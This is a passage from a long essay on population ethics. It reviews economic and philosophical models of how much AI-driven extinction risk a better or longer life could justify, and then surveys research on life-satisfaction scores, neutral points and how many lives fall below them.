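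That last consideration is weaker than it sounds, because in the worst futures the people with the power to stop would probably be benefiting, and their victims would have no say. This is a reason to try to prevent such regimes. But for someone who accepts Crisp's claim about torture, reducing the risk of such regimes can't make the future good, since some people will almost certainly be tortured in any long human future. Such a person may spend their life trying to reduce cruelty and still think that an empty world would be better.

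## Models of how much extinction risk a better life could justify

People may have to decide whether to accept some chance of extinction in return for a much better life. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. Many recent models concern artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect it to make people far richer and healthier but also think it might kill everyone. The same mathematics would apply to any technology with both effects.

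### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. If society stops using the AI before that happens, people keep their new standard of living forever.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with what people consume in a year. Let *u*(*c*) be the utility a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero, and let *u*′(*c*) be the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The value of a year of life is then

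*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Dividing the utility of the year by *u*′(*c*) converts it into units of consumption, and dividing the result by *c* expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption.

If growth is *g* and the yearly risk is *δ*, running the AI for slightly longer gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) for each person and loses *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should stop running it when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*, or 10 in this case.

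Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 for Americans today. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, meaning that people would give up about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. At the start, then, the 1 per cent risk from a year's use is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 per cent. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption, so *v* rises until it reaches 10.

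How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the table, present consumption is 1.

| Utility | Value of a year of life | Consumption when it reaches 10 | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (curvature 1) | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| Curvature 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Curvature 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

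With logarithmic utility, ln *c* has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. With curvature 2, solving 7*c* − 1 = 10 gives *c* = 11/7, which takes 4.5 years to reach.

The results differ so much because with logarithmic utility every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, while with curvature 2 each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. With curvature 2, utility is now 6 and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better and wouldn't justify much risk.

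The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the risk reduces the best period of use from 40 years to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

The size of the future population makes no difference in this model. If 500 trillion people will live after us, extinction is a far greater loss, but the higher standard of living also benefits far more people, and the two effects cancel out. They cancel out only because later generations in the model have no other way of becoming rich.

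The quality of present life does affect the result, through the figure of 6. If a year of life were worth three years' consumption instead of six, someone with curvature 2 would run the AI for about 10 years and accept a risk of nearly 10 per cent. If it were worth 12, they would never start. But the figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and it may reflect a fear of dying as well as how good their lives are. It is also a poor guide to large risks, so the model relies on the assumed curvature to extrapolate to them. A person who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death need not accept $3.3 million for a 1 in 3 chance.

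### When the technology also lengthens life

In a second version, Jones assumes that society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI, and that consumption would still grow by 2 per cent a year without the AI. People in this version have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and future utility counts for less the further away it is. The table shows the results for curvature 2.

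| Future | Discounted utility | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | – |
| AI with 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI with unlimited consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI with 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29.0% |

Society can accept extinction risk up to the point where the chance of survival multiplied by the new value equals 325. If the new value is 341.7, for example, the chance of survival must be at least 95.1 per cent, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent.

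When utility from consumption has an upper limit, doubling life expectancy to 200 years justifies far more extinction risk than unlimited consumption does. Extra years of life keep adding utility, although they count for less because they come later. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the promise of unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain death for everyone. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and economists usually assume more curvature than logarithmic utility has.

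If the AI only makes people richer, those who care more about the distant future accept less risk. Ordinary growth would eventually make later generations almost as well off anyway, so the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90 per cent. The figure is so high because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster, and the model adds up everyone's utility, much as the total view does. In a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the acceptable risk is 50 per cent. Someone who wants humanity to last but doesn't care how large it is would have little reason to accept the higher figure.

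Jones also leaves out the option of making the technology safer before using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is sometimes best.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches even higher figures by considering only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

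(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He counts life before and after the launch as good. The result depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch raised life expectancy from 40 more years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one third, or two thirds if life also became twice as good.

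Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during another year's wait, so the best time to launch is when a further year's reduction in risk no longer outweighs that chance. Applying Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent gives the following results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
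|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None, since the risk is already lower |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

People should launch early if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and fairly early if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom's more detailed models mostly favour short delays too. He suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years so researchers can test the actual system before full use. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and he does not recommend a particular policy.

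Bostrom also considers that extra years may become less valuable as life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. If the value of extra years diminishes at a rate taken from health economics, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. That would lower the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent. The limit would fall much further if years beyond seventy or so added almost nothing. He rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that these patients valued going on living, but little evidence of how much they would value a thousandth year.

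#### Future generations

The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live later. He does so deliberately. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the choice from the standpoint of existential risk, but set that aside for future work.

Leaving out future generations greatly raises the acceptable risk. Suppose that waiting until the technology is safe would deprive each of the 8 billion people now alive of 1,360 years of life, or about 11 trillion years in total. If 500 trillion people could live after them for 70 years each, extinction would prevent 35,000 trillion years of life. The highest acceptable risk on the total view would then be about 0.03 per cent. A 70-year-old could die during the delay, but future generations would lose almost nothing because they could still have the technology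 once it is safe.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival, not against ordinary deaths. Even so, a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity in this model. Binder adds that selfish actors should be willing to take larger gambles.

One could defend Bostrom's approach by denying that we have any reason to create happy people, but Thornley (2024) argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every such view has unacceptable implications in some cases. Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter. When a critic on LessWrong complained that the calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the approach as a complete view, but that it could be part of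 a more plausible one. That is reasonable, though it means the 97 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much risk would be acceptable overall.

### Whether danger makes people care less about the future

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. In their model, a person dies with probability *m* each year, and humanity ends with probability *M* each year. Selfish people multiply the value of a benefit *t* years away by [(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)]^*t*, because they must survive both risks to enjoy it. If births replace deaths, people who care as much about their descendants as about themselves multiply it by (1 − *M*)^*t*, because their descendants can enjoy the benefit after they die, unless humanity has ended.

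Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year. The table shows how much a benefit 50 years away is worth compared with the same benefit today.

| Yearly risk of extinction | To a selfish person | To someone who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 61% |
| 2% | 13% | 36% |

As the risk rises, everyone becomes more impatient, and long-term projects become less attractive. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk of extinction.

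That exception seems to cover most of the measures anyone would consider paying for, but it does not remove the paradox completely. If humanity faces a permanent yearly risk of 1 per cent, it can expect to last about 100 years, and halving the risk adds another 100. If the yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, halving it adds 1,000 years. So the same proportional reduction in a permanent danger is worth less when the danger is greater. But if the danger is temporary, like an asteroid heading for the Earth, removing a 10 per cent risk is worth ten times as much as removing a 1 per cent risk.

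Fear of extinction also probably explains little of people's actual impatience. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. Adding a percentage point for extinction would make little difference to that rate.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

In Jones's model, people are cautious because extra consumption does them less and less good. Someone can also be cautious about value itself. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of producing a future worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of producing one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 60 − 40 = +20.

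The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, that lets people give more weight to the worse outcomes. They start with the value of the worst outcome and add the improvement that the better one would bring, multiplied by a weight based on its probability. A cautious person might use the square of the probability:

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −100 + 72 = −28.

This person would prefer extinction, even though they agree with everyone else about how good each future would be and how likely it is. They would prefer survival only if the probability of the good future were at least 71 per cent.

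In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) defends this kind of caution with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second has a higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational.

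#### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew then applies the theory to humanity's future. His unit of value is a year of very happy human life, and his longest futures have a population of 10 billion for a billion years. The last two columns below show how much each future contributes to the value of the whole gamble, in trillions of units. One column uses ordinary expected value, and the other raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them.

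| Future | Value | Probability | Ordinary contribution | Cautious contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +100 | +0.3 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 | −1.5 |

Suppose you can donate either to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or to one that would bring about a peaceful, painless end to humanity. On the ordinary calculation, the first donation is much better. On the cautious calculation, the second is better because the miserable future outweighs the others. This degree of caution is not extreme. Someone with it would rather be sure of seeing 36 new birds than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

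Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept the conclusion that we should hasten extinction or to reject the utilitarian theory of value that leads to it. His probabilities are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the long happy future had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would contribute +10 trillion to the cautious calculation, and survival would easily be better.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not cautious themselves should choose cautiously here. He imagines eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section, and if she falls, she will pull everyone down. Five of the group would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to the wishes of the more cautious when we risk harming others. He argues that since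 many of the people affected by humanity's future are cautious, we should be cautious on their behalf.

#### Replies

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think that a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent would explain more naturally than Pettigrew's principle why the climber seems right to turn back. It would also explain why a surgeon seems permitted to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that it exists.

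They add that our choices affect which people will exist, and therefore how cautious those people are. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and be sure of a satisfactory life. Judged by the attitude to risk of whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the cautious child's attitude favours the sure life and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

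Mogensen identifies a related difficulty. To respect a person's attitude to risk, we need to know how well off they would be in every possible outcome, but future people will not exist in some of them.

These objections make it hard to justify caution by appealing to the wishes of future people, but they don't show that being cautious on one's own account is a mistake. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have another reply that applies to cautious people as well. However cautious we are, they argue, any probability we take away from a long miserable future is better moved to a good future than to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Neither point settles whether survival is better than extinction if some risk of misery remains.

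Mogensen questions whether extinction is the safe option. If humans died out, animals would go on living, and another species or a hostile AI might take our place. He also shows that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can change what a cautious person should prefer. Suppose someone who squares the probability of doing better can add 2 units of wellbeing to the world for certain or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. Considered alone, the gamble is worth 1 + 0.5² × 3 = 1.75, so they prefer the certain 2. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Then the world is worth 5.57 with the gamble and 5.4 with the certain 2, so they prefer the gamble. Their preference changes because the total is now uncertain whichever option they choose.

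With Pettigrew's figures, even extremely cautious people should prefer survival if we are uncertain enough about happiness and suffering on other planets. This helps to defend survival, but it seems odd that whether we should welcome our own extinction might depend on how uncertain we are about the happiness of aliens we will never meet.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

All these calculations assume some theory of value, and nobody can be sure which theory is right. One proposal is to treat theories like possible states of the world. We multiply the value each theory gives to an outcome by our confidence in that theory and add up the results.

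Take the generation of a hundred people with mixed lives, whose existence was worth +438 on the total view, −12 on a critical-level view with a threshold of 4.5, and −314 on negative utilitarianism. Someone who has 60 per cent confidence in the total view and 20 per cent in each of the others would get

0.6 × 438 − 0.2 × 12 − 0.2 × 314 = about +198,

so they should prefer that the generation exist.

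Mogensen points out that this method tends to make people more pessimistic than the total view alone would. Some plausible theories set a threshold above zero for a life to improve the world, but hardly any set one below zero, apart from the average view and its relatives. Being equally confident in the total view and in a threshold of 4.5 is like accepting a threshold of 2.25. The hundred lives would then be worth +213, halfway between +438 and −12. Similarly, many theories count inequality as bad and none that he knows of counts it as good, so any confidence in the theories that count it as bad weighs against a future with unequal lives.

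The main difficulty is comparing units between theories. If a unit of suffering on negative utilitarianism counts as much as ten units on the total view, the sum becomes about −368, and the generation should not exist. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed rescaling theories whose units we cannot compare, so that each theory's influence is proportional to our confidence in it. But when there are only two options, this makes the stakes the same on every theory. The total view's gain of 438 and the critical-level view's loss of 12 would then count equally. The decision would depend only on how much confidence we have in the theories on each side, and survival would win by 60 per cent to 40.

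We can also be uncertain about how cautious to be. Some philosophers think we must be cautious on behalf of future people, but Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks we must seek risks for them, so an average of these views would be somewhat cautious. If a theory only permits caution, he thinks we can ignore it, because following ordinary expected value is acceptable on both that theory and its rival.

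### Imposing the risk on other people

Even if everyone accepted the same model, they could disagree about how much risk to take. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and so would rationally accept larger gambles than rich people. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. People can't each choose their own level of extinction risk, because extinction would kill everyone.

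The comparison with surgery fails because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life for their own benefit, whereas a company or government that launches a dangerous technology also risks the lives of people who would have refused. Bostrom observes that we could treat the probability of extinction as the expected fraction of people who die. His first calculation would then also favour a procedure that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years. The procedure would raise average life expectancy, but few people would think this made it permissible.

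Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because either way each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people regard the two as different and might want stricter limits on extinction risk.

However, requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Pettigrew gives the example of nuclear power, which a government may permit even though some reasonable people think it too dangerous. Refusing to develop a technology also affects people without their consent, including patients whose lives it might have saved by producing a cure. The interests of the dying can still matter even if, as many people think, killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

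Between these extremes, we might ask whether the people at risk would share fairly in the benefits, whether a safer alternative is available, and whether they have a real say in the decision. The equations leave out all three questions. A vote might help, but an outvoted minority would still face the risk, and so would children too young to vote.

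## How people rate their lives and where they place zero

Jones inferred the value of a year of life from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. A more direct method is to ask people how their lives are going. The polling company Gallup does this in more than 140 countries, typically interviewing about 1,000 people a year in each. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which step they are on. Researchers call this question the Cantril ladder. Other pollsters ask about life satisfaction instead.

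In the 2026 edition of the World Happiness Report, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by their Gallup ladder scores, averaged over three years. Finland comes first with an average of 7.764 (The Star, *Happiness Report says it is better to be social than on social media*, 2026). Afghanistan comes last with 1.45, and Afghan women average 1.26. The top twenty countries are within a point of each other, while the bottom twenty are spread over about three points, so dropping one place means a much larger fall in score near the bottom.

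Most countries score somewhere in the middle. In Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, the median country's score for 2024 is 5.9. Gallup classes people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below. In the median country, 7 per cent of adults were in this group, down from 12 per cent in 2014. Helliwell and colleagues find that, of 136 countries, 79 have significantly higher scores than in 2006–2010 and 41 have significantly lower ones.

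Very low scores are fairly rare. The notes to *What We Owe the Future*, which use data published in 2017, put about 5 per cent of the world's population at 0 or 1 and another 5 per cent at 2. In the United Kingdom, about 1 per cent of people rate their life satisfaction below 2, according to official statistics cited in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026).

### Comparing one person's score with another's

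These averages are informative only if people use the numbers in roughly the same way. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* with two people, Peter and Anna, who are equally satisfied with their lives. Peter requires less satisfaction for each number, so he gives himself a higher score. Such differences cancel out in a large sample if they are random, but if everyone in Peter's country answers as he does, the country will look happier than it is.

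The researchers asked 128 people in the UK what they meant by a 10. About a third meant being as satisfied as any human could be, while 42 per cent meant being as satisfied as they personally could become. Someone with a serious chronic illness might reasonably give a much higher score on the second reading than on the first. The sample was too small to show whether people who used the second reading gave higher scores.

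Averaging ratings also requires the steps to be equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. In the same survey, 56 per cent of people said they used the scale this way. They also rated the sizes of circles and angles from 0 to 10, and for most of the scale their ratings rose in fairly even steps with the true sizes. This is mild evidence that people space their life ratings evenly too, though a life is harder to judge than the size of a shape.

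More worryingly for comparisons between countries, a country's rank can depend on which question people are asked. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) uses the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries in which the same people answered both the ladder question and the life satisfaction question. Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, with averages 2.7 points apart. Whichever step of the ladder Egyptians chose, their most common answer on satisfaction was 10. In Tanzania, people who put themselves at 0 on the ladder most often gave 0 for satisfaction too, but nearly half as many gave 10.

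The wording of the questions does not fully explain this. When Gallup put both questions to the same people between 2007 and 2010, the two rankings of countries were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with just under 0.6 in the newer survey. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) tests and rejects several simple explanations and leaves the discrepancy unsolved. It suggests that some people may answer almost at random. In many countries people also favour the round answers 0, 5 and 10. This matters for counts of very bad lives, which depend on how many people choose the lowest steps, because some of those who choose 0 may mean only that things are going badly.

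The scores do reflect real differences in people's lives. The same paper finds that unemployment, marriage, exercise and other circumstances are related to answers to both questions in similar ways, even in Egypt. Helliwell and colleagues can explain more than three quarters of the variation in national averages with six factors, including income, health and having someone to rely on. The blog Replication Index sensibly suggests paying more attention to the large gaps between countries at the top and bottom than to small ones like that between Finland and Denmark.

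### Why the scores need a neutral point

Even if scores were perfectly comparable, we would need to know where the neutral point is on the scale to tell which lives are worth living. Similarly, a thermometer marked from 0 to 10 could show that one room is warmer than another, but we couldn't tell whether either was above freezing without knowing where freezing is on the scale.

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, show how much depends on it. Their review, which the Happier Lives Institute dated 3 September 2026, uses a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Leaving aside other people's grief and any discount for later years, the value of extending a life is

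(score − neutral point) × years.

Saving the life of someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10 is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 units if it is 2. The table adds a second person, who would live for 30 years at 4, and the lowest and highest neutral points in the review.

| Neutral point | 30 years at 7 | 30 years at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | +193 | +103 |
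| 2 | +150 | +60 |
| 5 | +60 | −30 |
| 6.05 | +28.5 | −61.5 |

The choice of zero point affects only how much the extra years are worth for the person at 7, but it determines whether they are worth having at all for the person at 4.

The two obvious choices for the neutral point, 0 and 5, both have drawbacks. If it is 0, no life can be bad overall, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. If it is 5, the midpoint, then extending the lives of a large share of the world's population would be bad for them. Dupret and Plant regard this as a reason to think 5 is too high, though a pessimist could reply that it only shows how many bad lives there are. They also point out a rationale for 5, which is that if wellbeing is life satisfaction, someone who is exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied presumably has a wellbeing of zero. Numbers between 0 and 5 avoid both drawbacks,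 but it is hard to justify choosing 2 over 3.

### Asking people where zero is

Several groups of researchers have tried asking the public. Dupret and Plant found eight estimates.

| Estimate | What researchers asked about | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | The step at which life is worse than dying | 70 people, Ghana and Kenya |
| 1.26 | The satisfaction at which life stops being worth living | 79, UK |
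| 2.00 | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK |
| 2.39 | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| 2.49 | The level at which they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK |
| 2.54 | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| 5.30 | The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK |
| 6.05 | The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK |

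The mean is 2.82, or 2.58 if we weight the estimates by sample size. The two questions about policies account for nearly 90% of the weight, so they largely determine the weighted mean. The three lowest estimates came from three of the four questions with fewer than 80 respondents.

The wording of the question accounts for much of the spread. The estimates of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same British survey. Samuelsson and colleagues asked all 128 people where they would be on the scale if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their life, and nearly 70 per cent answered 5. The researchers also asked 79 of these people at what level their life would cease to be worth living, ignoring any effects on other people. Nearly half answered 0, another fifth answered 1, and about a sixth answered above 2.

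Many of these people therefore think they could be very dissatisfied with their lives and still have lives worth living. They may care about things other than satisfaction, and expect to keep enjoying music or their friends even if life as a whole had disappointed them. They may have imagined a bad year or two followed by recovery, although the researchers meant the level of satisfaction to be permanent. Some may have found it hard to set aside what their death would do to their families, or felt it would be wrong to call any but the most miserable life not worth living. The question is also difficult, and in an earlier trial with 24 people, many gave answers so strange that the researchers shortened and simplified the survey.

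The highest estimate also seems to measure something different. A "minimally acceptable" level might be one that people would tolerate as adequate, which is a higher standard than being better than nothing. If we leave out this estimate and the one about the balance of satisfaction, the other six average 1.87. That seems a better guide to what people think about life and death than 2.82, which averages answers to different questions.

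The lower estimates also have problems. The figure of 2 appears in British Treasury guidance, but Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, partly because the underlying study is unavailable. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, some of the participants misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that no step of the ladder is below neutral, while a sizeable minority gave answers implying that life at step 0 is infinitely bad, so the average may not represent anyone's view.

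Most of the British respondents were also guessing about lives very unlike their own. None of the 128 rated their own life satisfaction at 0 or 1, but nearly 70 per cent of those who answered the question about life's worth put the threshold at one of those two levels. The people in Ghana and Kenya gave the lowest figure of all. Perhaps people closer to hardship find it harder to call such a life worse than death, but they may also have used the ladder differently, and 70 people are too few to tell.

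These questions are also mostly about whether a life is worth continuing. Benatar sets a higher bar for starting a life, but the answers to the policy questions give little sign that the public does. The average was 2.39 when people thought about saving others from dying and 2.54 when they thought about saving them from non-existence. It is unclear whether respondents took the second to mean creating new people.

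A larger survey would narrow the margin of error, but we would still have to decide which question to ask. For a hedonist, a life is worth continuing if it will be happy on balance, so the neutral point should come from a happiness scale, and life satisfaction is at most indirect evidence of it. Dupret and Plant suggest that people may choose 2 on the satisfaction scale because they expect to be neither happy nor unhappy at about that level. But if wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each person where to put the neutral point, and then there is no single number to find.

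### How many people fall below it

To estimate how many people have lives below neutral, we need a distribution of scores as well as a neutral point. Grilo (2022), in *Global life satisfaction distribution*, built a distribution for 2020 from the averages and spreads of ladder scores in 142 countries. In it, 6.4 per cent of people fell below a neutral point of 0.949, a compromise between the African and British figures then available. MacAskill tentatively guessed about 10 per cent. Interpolating between Grilo's figures gives the shares for other neutral points.

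| Neutral point | Share of people below it |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | About 4% |
| 1.26 | About 9% |
| 2 | About 15% |
| 2.82 | About 22% |
| 5 | About 47% |
| 6.05 | About 60% |

The figures range from about 300 million to nearly 5 billion out of 8 billion people. Someone who accepts a critical-level view would need to set an even higher bar for a life to improve the world.

The percentages for low neutral points are probably too high. Grilo's model puts 15 per cent of people below 2, while only about 5 per cent of people in the surveys answered 0 or 1. One reason may be the formula for the spread within each country, which divides by 0.95 instead of the 1.96 normally used for a 95 per cent confidence interval. By itself, that would roughly double the spread and put too many people at the extremes. Correcting it would change the percentages much less for neutral points near the middle of the scale.

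The blog Astral Codex Ten points out a more basic difficulty: the people who rated their lives were not the ones who said where neutral is. Afghan women rated their lives 1.26 on average, which happens to equal the level at which the British respondents said life would stop being worth living. It would be rash to infer anything about the worth of these women's lives from the opinions of 79 people in Britain.

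### Hours that people would skip

Another approach is to ask about shorter periods and add them up. Gallup asks people whether they felt various emotions during a lot of the previous day. In 2024, 39 per cent said they had worried a lot and 26 per cent said they had felt sadness. Helliwell and colleagues find that positive emotions are about twice as frequent as negative ones, but frequency doesn't show how intense the emotions were. An earlier analysis found that 74 per cent of people felt more positive than negative emotions the day before. *What We Owe the Future* objects in its notes that this analysis counted smiling or laughing as equal to feeling depressed. It takes much less happiness to smile during a day than it takes misery to call oneself depressed.

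In his doctoral thesis, *Happiness from the Bottom Up*, Killingsworth (2012) tried to find a natural zero by measuring happiness in units of time. On this measure, an hour is bad if a person would be better off without it. He found that people experienced roughly 40 per cent of their time as negative, and that after weighing the bad periods against the good, life was positive overall, "but only moderately so".

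MacAskill reports what seems to be a later version of this research, by Killingsworth and two other psychologists. His notes date it to 2020, and it was still unpublished when his book appeared in 2022. According to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022), the researchers contacted about 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. They then asked whether people would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip straight to drinking it. On average, people would have skipped about 40 per cent of their waking time.

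People would skip about 6.4 hours of a 16-hour waking day. The blog's author calculates that this adds up to 23 years of an average American's adult life, but that figure includes time spent asleep. The waking hours alone come to about 15 years.

The blog's title claims more than the evidence supports. People might want to skip an enjoyable hour because they are impatient for the next one. MacAskill gives the example of being tempted to skip a pleasant drive to a theme park. If you skipped it, you would miss the drive and the theme park would be no better.

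He gives two reasons to doubt that impatience explains the results. First, in a smaller study, people looked back on the previous day and said which parts they would rather have skipped. The share they would have skipped was similar, even though nobody can be impatient for something that has already happened. Second, happier people skip less. He argues that if people skipped whatever was worse than what came next, happy and unhappy people would skip equally often.

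These replies make it unlikely that impatience explains all of the 40 per cent, but it could still explain part of it. People who would skip a dull half hour on a bus may also not consider that they are giving up part of their life. Someone who skipped 6.4 hours every day would experience only 9.6 waking hours.

People would also skip some hours that have value. A novelist might happily skip a hard morning's writing and find the chapter finished, but on an objective list theory that includes achievement, she would lose something by not having written it. A man sitting with his dying father, on the other hand, may be miserable and still refuse to skip a minute, so the number of skipped hours could also understate how much time is unpleasant.

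Even if every skipped hour is bad, and these hours make up 40 per cent of the waking day, the day's value also depends on how intense the good and bad hours are. If they are equally intense, the day is still well worth having, since 9.6 good hours outweigh 6.4 bad ones. The bad hours would have to be, on average, one and a half times as intense as the good ones to cancel them out. Waiting for a bus is usually much less bad than dinner with friends is good, but a few hours of severe pain could outweigh a whole week of dinners.

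### Illness, hindsight and suicide

Health economists have long used questions that allow for lives worse than death. In a time trade-off, they ask people how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in a state of illness. If the answer is eight years, the state gets a value of 0.8. If people would rather die at once than live through the ten years, it gets a value below zero. In 1997 Paul Dolan used interviews with nearly 3,000 people in Britain to value the states described by a standard health questionnaire. The worst state, which includes confinement to bed, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, had a value of −0.594.

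So people don't think being alive is always better than being dead, which is a further reason to doubt that the neutral point is 0. But most of the people who assign values to these states have never been in them. They may underestimate how much patients adapt, or be unable to imagine what years of extreme pain are like. The values also cover only health, so we can't use them to rate the life of a healthy person who is lonely and poor.

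Another test is whether people would live their lives again. Schopenhauer thought that no sincere and clear-headed person, at the end of life, would want to go through it again. Benjamin Franklin wrote in his autobiography that he would have no objection to repeating his life from the beginning, though he would have liked to correct some faults, as authors do in a second edition.

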